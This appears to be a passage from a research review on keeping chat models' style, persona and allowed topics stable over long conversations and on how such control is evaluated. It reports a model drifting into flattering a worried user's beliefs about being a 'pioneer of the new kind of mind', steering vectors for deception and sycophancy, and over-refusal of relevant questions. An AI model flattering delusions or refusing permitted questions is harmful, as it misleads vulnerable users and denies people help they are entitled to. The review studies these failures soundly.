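The first reason is sound, although λ is not as convenient as it seems. The same value affects different emotions differently, joy declined at the highest values, and surprise did not change at any value, so someone has to calibrate each vector separately. Amplifying the contrast between two prompts during decoding also gives a continuous setting, and it needs no pairs. Many users may not want a continuous setting, given that ChatGPT's menus offer three positions.

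The argument that vectors can capture a style nobody has put into words holds for vectors that come from real text, like those of Diallo and colleagues or FleetPilot, but not when a language model writes the pairs from a description or a vector imitates a prompt, because somebody has then already described the style. Examples in a prompt can also show a style without describing it, and they provided most of the result in FleetPilot's tests. On abstracts, prompting with the best number of examples scored 0.377, and FleetPilot, which uses examples and vectors together, scored 0.399.

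Anyone who can type a message can ask for a style, but adding a vector requires running the model oneself or using a provider that offers the option. Developers with that access may do best to use both. On the formatting test, using one of Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer vectors alongside the written instruction raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose much more, from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

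## Holding a style or topic over many turns

A developer who wants a cheerful assistant will want it to stay cheerful through the thirtieth reply, but most tests of control use much shorter conversations. The human study by See and colleagues, for example, used conversations of six turns.

As a conversation grows, the instruction in the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the model's input. Suppose the system prompt has 100 tokens, each user message has 50 and each reply has 200. The system prompt is two-thirds of the input before the first reply, but only 2% after 20 rounds. The rest of the input also affects the style, and it includes the model's own replies, so one flat reply in a cheerful chat makes another more likely. The user may also change the subject or ask for something that the instruction doesn't cover.

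### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under a different system prompt. For example, one copy had to be joyful while the other always had to reply in French. To test the French speaker at a given round, they replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program then estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats and memorised facts, each with its own scoring program.

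In 200 conversations between two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the model followed its own instruction less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. The model still drifted from its own instruction when the other copy had no system prompt.

Li and colleagues suspected that the attention mechanism causes models to follow the system prompt less over many turns. Each of a transformer's attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. In the head they examined, the total weight on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the conversation's growing length were the only cause, the weight would also shrink during the reply. The researchers suggest that the model's own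 words have internal representations close to those of the prompt, while the user's words introduce something new. Attention to the prompt and compliance with it fall together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Longer chats and newer models

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation off at various points and asked the same test questions each time, so that they could separate the effect of length from that of the question. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests for things like recipes and travel plans.

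The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, but faster when the model had tasks to do. The conversations fitted easily within the models' context windows, so the description of the character was still in the input. The models went back to their default manner instead of becoming erratic. By the end, 41% fewer patterns of wording distinguished the characters' answers from the default ones. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some.

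*SEQUOR* (2026) tests requirements taken from real conversations, and compliance fell as the chat got longer, even with only one requirement. In the 50-turn dialogues in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), accuracy fell by more than 11% with one requirement, 38% with several at once and 40% when the user added them one at a time. System prompts usually contain several requirements, so the larger drops are probably more typical.

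It is unclear whether drift eventually stops. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in rewriting tasks and in a benchmark of realistic multi-turn tasks. But in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), simulated students were still drifting when the conversations ended at turn 28. One possible reason for the difference is that a user's requests in a task keep reminding the model of its goal, whereas small talk doesn't.

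### Repeating the instruction

Leins and colleagues also tested reminders. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations in total. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated 18 symptoms in the latest messages, for a total score of up to 54. Some conversations received reminders on a fixed schedule, and others only when the score had moved too far from its starting value. The software removed each reminder after one reply.

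| Text added | When | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

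The last column covers only the period after turn 8, when the extra text could first have an effect. Waiting for drift before intervening brought no clear overall benefit. The best method used a separate model to compare the current symptom ratings with the first ones and write a short correction. However, this model was given ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so it could correct exactly what the study measured. The judges also saw only the latest four messages, and some of the decline may mean only that the students had stopped talking about their symptoms.

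Repeating explicit requirements can be very effective. *Instruction Capacity* reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%, but each copy takes up space in the context. The system in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) instead stores lasting instructions separately and includes them whenever it rebuilds the model's input. In the paper's example, the user asks for every reply to begin with the letter r. Both this system and the ordinary one comply in turn 1 and fail in turn 4, but only this system complies again in turn 10.

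### Raising attention to the instruction

Li and colleagues' own remedy, split-softmax, changes the attention weights directly. It raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scales the other weights down so the total stays 1. If π is 0.04 and k is 0.5, the share rises to 0.2 and every other weight falls by a sixth. A smaller k has a stronger effect, and k = 1 changes nothing.

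The researchers compared methods at settings that reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about the same amount. Split-softmax did at least as well as repeating the prompt or amplifying its effect on word scores. Amplification worked very well in the first round but poorly later. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation but worse towards the end. The comparison used only five system prompts. Split-softmax also requires access to the model's internals.

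Changing the prompt's layout can also raise the model's attention to its instructions. In *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024) wanted a model to follow a prescribed support strategy, such as offering a different perspective. With the standard layout, the replies became more general as the conversation went on, whatever the strategy. They measured the attention from a reply's tokens to the tokens describing the strategy, averaged over all layers and heads. They then tried layouts that kept only the last few messages as chat turns and moved the older ones into the system prompt.

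In the most stable layout, only the latest message remained a chat turn, and the older messages came before the strategy instructions. The researchers used this layout to generate about 37,000 training replies with a larger Llama 2 model. They then fine-tuned two smaller models to produce such replies from the standard layout. The table gives attention on a logarithmic scale, so values closer to zero mean more attention.

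| Version | Llama 2 7B, strategy followed | Attention | Llama 3 8B, strategy followed | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layout | 14.4% | −7.29 | 59.4% | −6.92 |
| New layout | 76.5% | −6.11 | 81.1% | −5.76 |
| Fine-tuned, standard layout | 93.3% | −6.13 | 94.0% | −5.76 |

Across the versions of Llama 2, attention and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. But attention does not fully explain accuracy, because fine-tuning gave much higher accuracy than the new layout did, with almost the same attention. The classifier that measured accuracy was trained on the same kind of generated replies, so it may favour the fine-tuned models. But human annotators also preferred the fine-tuned Llama 2, in 79% of comparisons. The study did not test whether the prescribed strategies helped anyone.

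### The assistant axis

An assistant can also drift from the default manner it learned in character training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for this drift in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and averaged the activations for each role. The assistant axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles, which is how a steering vector is built. A reply's position along the axis indicates how assistant-like the model's state is.

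The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with each conversation lasting up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the default in coding and writing help but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one of these discussions, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen told the user they were a "pioneer of the new kind of mind".

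The position depended mainly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation, so conversation length alone cannot account for this kind of drift. The drift can also reverse. When Qwen was playing a criminal character, a series of practical questions brought it back towards the default persona. This fits the results on fictional characters, since practical tasks make a model more like an assistant, which stabilises the default persona but weakens any other.

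#### Limiting the activations

To hold the default in place, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position along the axis, a method they call activation capping. With h for the activation, v for the axis scaled to length 1 and τ for the minimum, each affected layer computes

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the minimum is 3 and the position h · v is 5, the formula changes nothing. If the position is 1, the formula adds 2v to raise it to 3. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the formula does not alter the model while it is behaving normally.

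The researchers set τ near the assistant's average position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. When they replayed the conversation about AI, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's beliefs. However, the users were simulated, and none of the models was a frontier or reasoning model. The same formula might hold a different persona in place if it used that persona's vector, but Lu and colleagues tested it only on the default persona.

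### Staying within allowed subjects

Topic control in a long chat is often about what the assistant should decline to discuss. An airline's booking assistant should help with flights but not with homework. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, created training data for this at NVIDIA:

1. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as health, banking and travel, with a detailed system prompt for each.
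2. A language model wrote two conversations per scenario that kept to the prompt, 1,080 in all.
3. The model then wrote five distractors for each conversation, meaning user messages that lead away from the task, and chose where to insert them. After a flight booking, one distractor asks how to get a pilot's licence.
4. The researchers added a standard refusal after each distractor.

They made one version of the dialogues with GPT-4 Turbo and another with the open model Mixtral, and fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter model on each. The test used banking conversations, which were not in the training data. Two experts also wrote harder distractors for 20 of these conversations.

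| Model | Synthetic distractors refused | Human distractors refused | Relevant messages answered, human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% | 99.7% |
| Mixtral | 47.3% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 43B, before this training | 22.9% | 10.1% | 99.1% |
| 43B, GPT-4 dialogues | 99.2% | 74.7% | 99.5% |
| 43B, Mixtral dialogues | 99.8% | 94.9% | 96.7% |

The synthetic distractors were too easy because most changed the subject abruptly. The human ones stayed closer to the previous message. For example, after a booking to Miami, a question about the best beaches nearby seems natural but is outside the assistant's task.

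The model in the last row made the opposite error. It caught the most human distractors, but about one in five of its refusals answered a relevant message. Mixtral had mislabelled some relevant messages as distractors, and the researchers' filter may have missed a few. The researchers also scored replies by searching for phrases from the standard refusal, which gives an advantage to models trained on it. They also tried replacing the refusal with replies that acknowledge the digression and lead back to the task, which would be less abrupt for the user.

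The models followed distractors more often later in a conversation. Before the training, the 43B model followed 22% of them in the first turn and 86% in the ninth. After the training, it followed 0% and 2%. GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose from 14% to 19% over the same turns.

The check can also be a separate step. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to reason about whether a message was on topic, it caught 57.6% of the human distractors. However, it also flagged 3.1% of relevant messages, up from 0.3%, and the extra step slows the conversation. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reuses the dataset to test guard models, which classify messages for another model.

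Later models still make both errors. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, set up 20 open models as 21 kinds of specialist assistant and asked them relevant questions, plainly off-topic questions, and off-topic questions disguised as relevant ones. These are some of the English results:

| Model | Relevant answered | Off-topic refused | Disguised refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
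| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Mistral refused disguised questions best, but it also refused more than a quarter of the relevant ones. Adding short prompts that directed the model back to its rules or to the real question improved refusals, by up to 41% for Llama, while steering the activations helped little. *Refusal Steering* (2025) had more success with vectors for a single forbidden subject. These vectors made a model refuse 72% of political prompts with only a modest increase in other refusals, but when their strength was set to aim for 100%, the model also refused most ordinary questions.

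## Side effects on other attributes, and how control is measured

Asking a model for one style can also change others. For example, an assistant told to be friendly may become less professional, and a test that measures only friendliness would not detect this.

### Asking for one style and getting others

Cho and colleagues measured how common such side effects are. They read 586 papers about conversational agents, published between January 2023 and June 2025, and collected the style words from the prompts in 125 of them. Of the 461 different terms, three-quarters appeared in only one paper. Sixteen appeared in at least five, and they dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short" from these to hold length constant. The remaining 13 were friendly, polite, empathetic, caring, engaging, outgoing, curious, helpful, informative, expert, professional, efficient and impartial.

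They tested eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5-mini, on 100 requests that people had sent to chatbots and 100 openings of everyday conversations:

1. The model answered each message under a neutral prompt that named only the topic. It then answered five times under the same prompt plus a sentence such as "Please be friendly in your response."
2. Every prompt also gave a target length, which was the average length of the model's neutral replies to that message when it had no limit.
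3. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, saw a styled reply and the neutral one in random order and chose which was, for example, more professional. It did this for all 13 styles.

Win rates for unrequested styles differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. With 500 comparisons for each pair of styles, chance would produce a difference of about two to four points. The average includes harmless shifts, such as friendly replies also being more polite. Practical styles, such as expert and informative, tended to rise together, as did social styles, and most conflicts were between the two groups.

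In everyday conversation, Llama's friendly replies won only 188 of 500 comparisons on being professional, or 37.6%. To rank such cases, Cho and colleagues compared each shift with the similarity in meaning of the two words, as measured by an embedding model. They put both on a common scale. The win rate was 12.4 points too low, which gives N = −0.789, and the words were more alike than average, which gives Z = 1.467. The side-effect score is

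|N − Z| × min(|N|, |Z|) = 2.256 × 0.789 = 1.78

The score is zero unless N and Z have opposite signs and the win rate differs significantly from 50%. A nonzero score therefore indicates a shift that one would not expect from the similarity between the words.

A win rate of 37.6% doesn't mean that the replies were unprofessional, because the judge had to choose one of the two and a slight difference could decide every comparison. But the effect was much stronger in some other models. Friendly replies from Qwen3.5-27B won only 9% of comparisons on professionalism.

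### Four repairs

Cho and colleagues then tried to correct the highest-scoring side effect for each model and kind of conversation. The changes below are in percentage points of win rate. A positive change in the other style means it moved in the intended direction.

| Repair | Requested style | Other style | Cases where the requested style crossed 50% | Cases where the other style ended on the right side of 50% |
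|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −13.5 | +28.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Steering vector | −21.9 | +19.2 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | −26.9 | +29.8 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −22.1 | +26.6 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Prompting asks for a reply that is "friendly but professional" or, where the other style had risen, "impartial but not professional". The steering method adds a vector for the other style while the prompt still asks for the first style. Fine-tuning trains the model on replies written under the longer prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer those replies to ones written under the original prompt. Prompting was tested on all eight models, and the other methods only on the six with open weights.

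The simplest repair did best on three of the four measures. DPO could overcorrect badly. In Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the win rate for "professional" from 15% to 89% but lowered the win rate for "friendly" from 94% to 43%.

The repairs tend to weaken the requested style because the same words affect both the style and the attribute being repaired. Cho and colleagues compared the wording of replies from one model, Gemma 4 E4B. Its friendly replies added words like "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance, good wishes and follow-up questions. The repaired replies used fewer of the warmest words, which made them more professional but less friendly. Expert replies also lost efficiency, because they covered alternatives and rare cases before the answer the user needed. The fixed length may worsen these conflicts, since warm wording leaves less room for substance.

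The design of the repairs probably also explains some of the loss. DPO trains the model to avoid the purely friendly reply, and the researchers chose the layer for each steering vector based only on its effect on the other style. Some side effects needed no repair. Asking Gemma 4 31B to be impartial made it slightly more professional (55%), which few developers would mind, but asking it to be "impartial but not professional" cut its win rate for being impartial from 75% to 39%.

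### Failed control, or what the words mean?

Even perfect control would have side effects, because applying Bayes' rule for one attribute changes every attribute correlated with it. In the painted kitchen example, applying the rule for "cheerful" cuts the share of replies that contain a question from 60% to 20%.

If asking for a style works like conditioning on it, side effects should be symmetric, so when asking for one style raises another, the reverse request should do the same. For yes-or-no attributes a and b, p(b | x, a) is greater than p(b | x) exactly when p(a | x, b) is greater than p(a | x), because both mean that a and b occur together more often than chance given x. Cho and colleagues found exceptions. Asking for helpful replies made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful. This isn't proof, because styles are matters of degree and the rule is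 for yes-or-no attributes, but it suggests that each style word has its own set of effects on a model's replies.

A better test of control is to ask for both styles. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was asked to be "friendly but professional", its win rate rose from 70% to 83% for friendly and from 36% to 81% for professional. The two styles are compatible, so most of these side effects seem to result from incomplete requests. If a developer names both styles and still loses one, that is a failure of control.

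### Setting several attributes at once

Combining two styles is harder with steering vectors than with a prompt, which can name both. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with adding vectors together. One vector may be much longer than the other. Among the personality traits examined at one layer, lengths differed by a factor of up to 2.8. The vectors may also point partly against each other. The "concise" and "expert" vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.45, where 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

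If both vectors have length 1, adding them moves the activation only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 in the concise direction. If the expert vector were 2.8 times as long, the movement would be 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, away from concise.

The conflict between the concise and expert tones more likely reflects the training text, where experts tend to explain at length, than a shortage of dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, so some attributes must overlap if there are more than d of them. But activations have thousands of dimensions, which is plenty for five tones.

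#### Rotating instead of adding

ORBIT replaces the sum of vectors with a single rotation. The current activation is h, and vₖ is the steering vector of attribute k, scaled to length 1.

1. The software collects two directions per attribute, the steering vector and the main remaining difference between the contrasting texts. Together they span a small subspace.
2. For each attribute, it computes gₖ = max(0, −h · vₖ), which is zero if the activation already leans towards the attribute.
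3. It adds up the vectors gₖvₖ and scales the result to length 1, which gives the target direction t.
4. It splits h into the part inside the subspace, h_in, and the rest, h_rest. The new activation is ‖h_in‖ t + h_rest.

In a simple example that leaves out the second directions, two attributes lie along the first two axes. If h is (−3, −4, 7), the values of g are 3 and 4, and t is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The part of h inside the subspace has length 5, so the new activation is (3, 4, 7). The total length and the third number, which might represent the subject of the reply, stay the same. Because the rotation doesn't make activations longer, the software can apply it in every layer.

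Rotation alone often has a limited effect, so Ghasemi and colleagues usually add a small extra push towards the attributes and tune its strength for each combination. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on five tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) and five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). GPT-4o-mini scored each attribute from 0 to 10. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

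| Attributes requested | Unsteered | Added vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 | 6.14 |
| Two tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Three tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |
| One trait | 1.40 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Two traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| Three traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 3.83 |

ORBIT did best in most settings, and coherence stayed within about five points of the unsteered model's on a 100-point scale. A comparison on Llama 3.2 3B supports the idea of a shared subspace. Separate rotations for empathy and sycophancy left sycophancy near its starting score of 1.9, while ORBIT raised sycophancy to 3.4 and empathy from 6.8 to 8.8.

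Controlling three tones at once remained difficult. On average, ORBIT improved only 39% of the requested tones in each Llama 3.1 8B reply, about the same as added vectors. The study also did not compare ORBIT with a prompt that simply asks for all the attributes.

The average score in the unsteered column rises from 3.86 to 5.16 across the rows, although it should stay about the same because every tone appears equally often in the combinations. The judge probably scores a tone differently when it rates others alongside it, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

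Another approach is to train the controls together. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) uses a small trained gate to set the strength of each vector. A gate trained alone is not exposed to activations that other vectors have changed, so the paper proposes training all the gates with every vector active. Each new combination of vectors then requires another training run.

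#### Averages that hide failure

Measured success with several attributes also depends on whether their scores are averaged or a text must get all of them right. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-ran 12 control methods with the same data and classifiers. One of them, Multi CTG, had to produce one of two sentiments and one of four topics. It got 50.1% of sentiments and 24.9% of topics right, an average of 37.5%, which is what guessing would give. It got both right in 12.5% of texts, which is also chance. PPLM averaged 73.2% but got both right in only 51.9% of texts.

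### Circular scores and weak classifiers

A method looks better than it is when the classifier that steered it also scores it. Madotto and colleagues' adapters beat unsteered DialoGPT by 50 points when scored by the classifier used in steering. On the five attributes that had a separate classifier, the lead averaged 39 points when that classifier did the scoring.

The extreme case is a program that edits a text until its score is in the target range and is then evaluated by how often the score is in that range. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) lists this as one of the weaknesses of its test.

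The data can also make an evaluation circular. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) describes a topic classifier trained on one part of a news dataset and used to score models trained on another part. Although the articles were different, the classifier and the models both learned the same newspapers' definition of "business". Castillo and colleagues note that in AxBench, the language model that judges the replies also wrote the examples used to train the steering vectors. This could favour the vectors over methods that did not use those examples.

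A separate classifier can still be too weak to measure control accurately. Suppose it recognises 80% of cheerful replies and wrongly accepts 20% of the others as cheerful. A method that succeeds half the time scores 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 74%. The measured difference is 24 points, although the actual difference is 40, and perfect control would score only 80%. The classifier for 217 styles recognised 13.0% of human examples, so a model that wrote exactly like those people would also score 13.0%.

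Measured accuracy also varies between classifiers. In Lorandi and Belz's tests, three classifiers gave GeDi sentiment accuracies of 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. The first two were trained on film reviews, as GeDi was. The third was trained on Yelp reviews, but it also missed more than a quarter of one class in a check, so either its training data or its own errors could explain the gap.

Most of the 12 methods did worse when re-run than their developers had reported, but a method that works can still score low in a re-run. DExperts scored 50.4% for sentiment, about chance, although people in the original study had found its control effective. A problem with the new setup seems a more likely explanation than a method that never worked.

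A classifier also has to pick one of its labels for nonsense text, even when none applies. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) therefore used an LLM judge as well as classifiers. One method was supposed to write fluent reviews, but of the 20 texts the judge assessed, nine were incoherent and the other 11 were off topic.

### Why low perplexity can mislead

Bland or repetitive text gets the best perplexity scores because it is the most predictable. In the topic test, CTRL had the lowest, and so best, perplexity, at 17.9, but only 8.5% of its three-word runs were distinct, compared with 59% to 89% for the other methods. GeDi had the most varied text and a perplexity of 112.

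Lorandi and Belz prefer a measure called SLOR, which allows for rare words. For a text S with n tokens,

SLOR = (1/n) × [ln p(S) − ln p_u(S)]

where p(S) is the language model's probability for the text and p_u(S) is the product of the probabilities its tokens have without any context. A text full of unusual words has a low p(S), but its p_u(S) is low too. This corrected some strange results for Falcon, a prompted chat model whose perplexity had been in the thousands. It did nothing about repetition, since CTRL came first on SLOR as well. Fluency scores need a measure of variety beside them.

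### How well LLM judges agree with people

Cho and colleagues checked their judge by having GPT-5.5 repeat 844,154 of its comparisons. The two models made the same choice 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After averaging, their win rates for each pair of styles differed by only 3.4 points. Individual verdicts were therefore noisy, but the overall pattern held with both judges. However, the two models could share a bias, and no people took part in the check.

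Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared LLM judges with people directly. Three judges rated 2,500 replies from 25 models on five aspects of their manner, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies. The correlations between the two sets of model averages were:

| Aspect | Correlation between people and judges |
|---|---|
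| Guardedness | .63 |
| Responsiveness | .59 |
| Boldness | .55 |
| Verbosity | .53 |
| Deference | .25 |

The average was .51. Because the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect judge could have reached only .55 to .78, so the judges did reasonably well on everything except deference.

Earlier studies that Contreras cites found that LLM judges favour longer answers and answers from their own model. Here, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, and people's at .44. The questions were about disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers rather than length, so the judges may have relied too much on length. But part of the gap is noise, and correcting for it would raise the human correlation to about .79.

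Using several LLM judges doesn't remove a bias they share. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. A study that used LLM judges to check models' self-reports could therefore reach a conclusion that people would reject.

#### Which people?

Human ratings also depend on who gives them. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rate 200 supportive conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the median was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts less.

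Agreement depended as much on the question as on who was rating. Experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) but poorly on whether it conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). Raters can see advice in the text, but they have to infer understanding. Agreement on whether a reply is "friendly" or "professional" would probably fall between the two.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives a starker example, although it concerns summaries rather than style. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers who rated the same 1,600 summaries. The gap remained with a judge 64 times larger. The crowdworkers were consistent as a group, so they seem to have valued different things from the experts.

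Ordinary raters often disagree about writing. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored outreach messages, and the average correlation between them was 0.28. The LLM judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports higher human agreement, at 0.64 on style and 0.78 on content. Automatic style measures did worst when the same model had written both texts for the same task, and tests of style control usually compare texts of this kind.

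### What a sound evaluation includes

A test of a new method for cheerful replies could avoid most of these problems as follows:

1. **Fair comparisons.** The same model answers the same dialogue histories without steering, with a plain request for cheerfulness and with the new method. The replies have similar lengths, and every method gets the same number of attempts.
2. **Independent scoring.** The attribute classifier comes from different data and plays no part in steering or in choosing replies. The study also reports how many cheerful human replies it recognises.
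3. **Side effects.** Raters judge relevance, correctness and a few unrequested styles too. If the method sets several attributes, the main result is the share of replies that have all of them.
4. **Named human judges.** People compare replies without knowing which method wrote them, and the study says who they were and how far they agreed. About 400 independent comparisons give a win rate near 50% a margin of error of five points.
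5. **A checked LLM judge.** The judge takes over the larger comparison only after it has matched those people on cheerfulness itself. Agreement on general quality, or with another language model, is not enough.
6. **A range of conditions.** The test covers several strengths, rare as well as common attributes, and conversations long enough for the style to fade.
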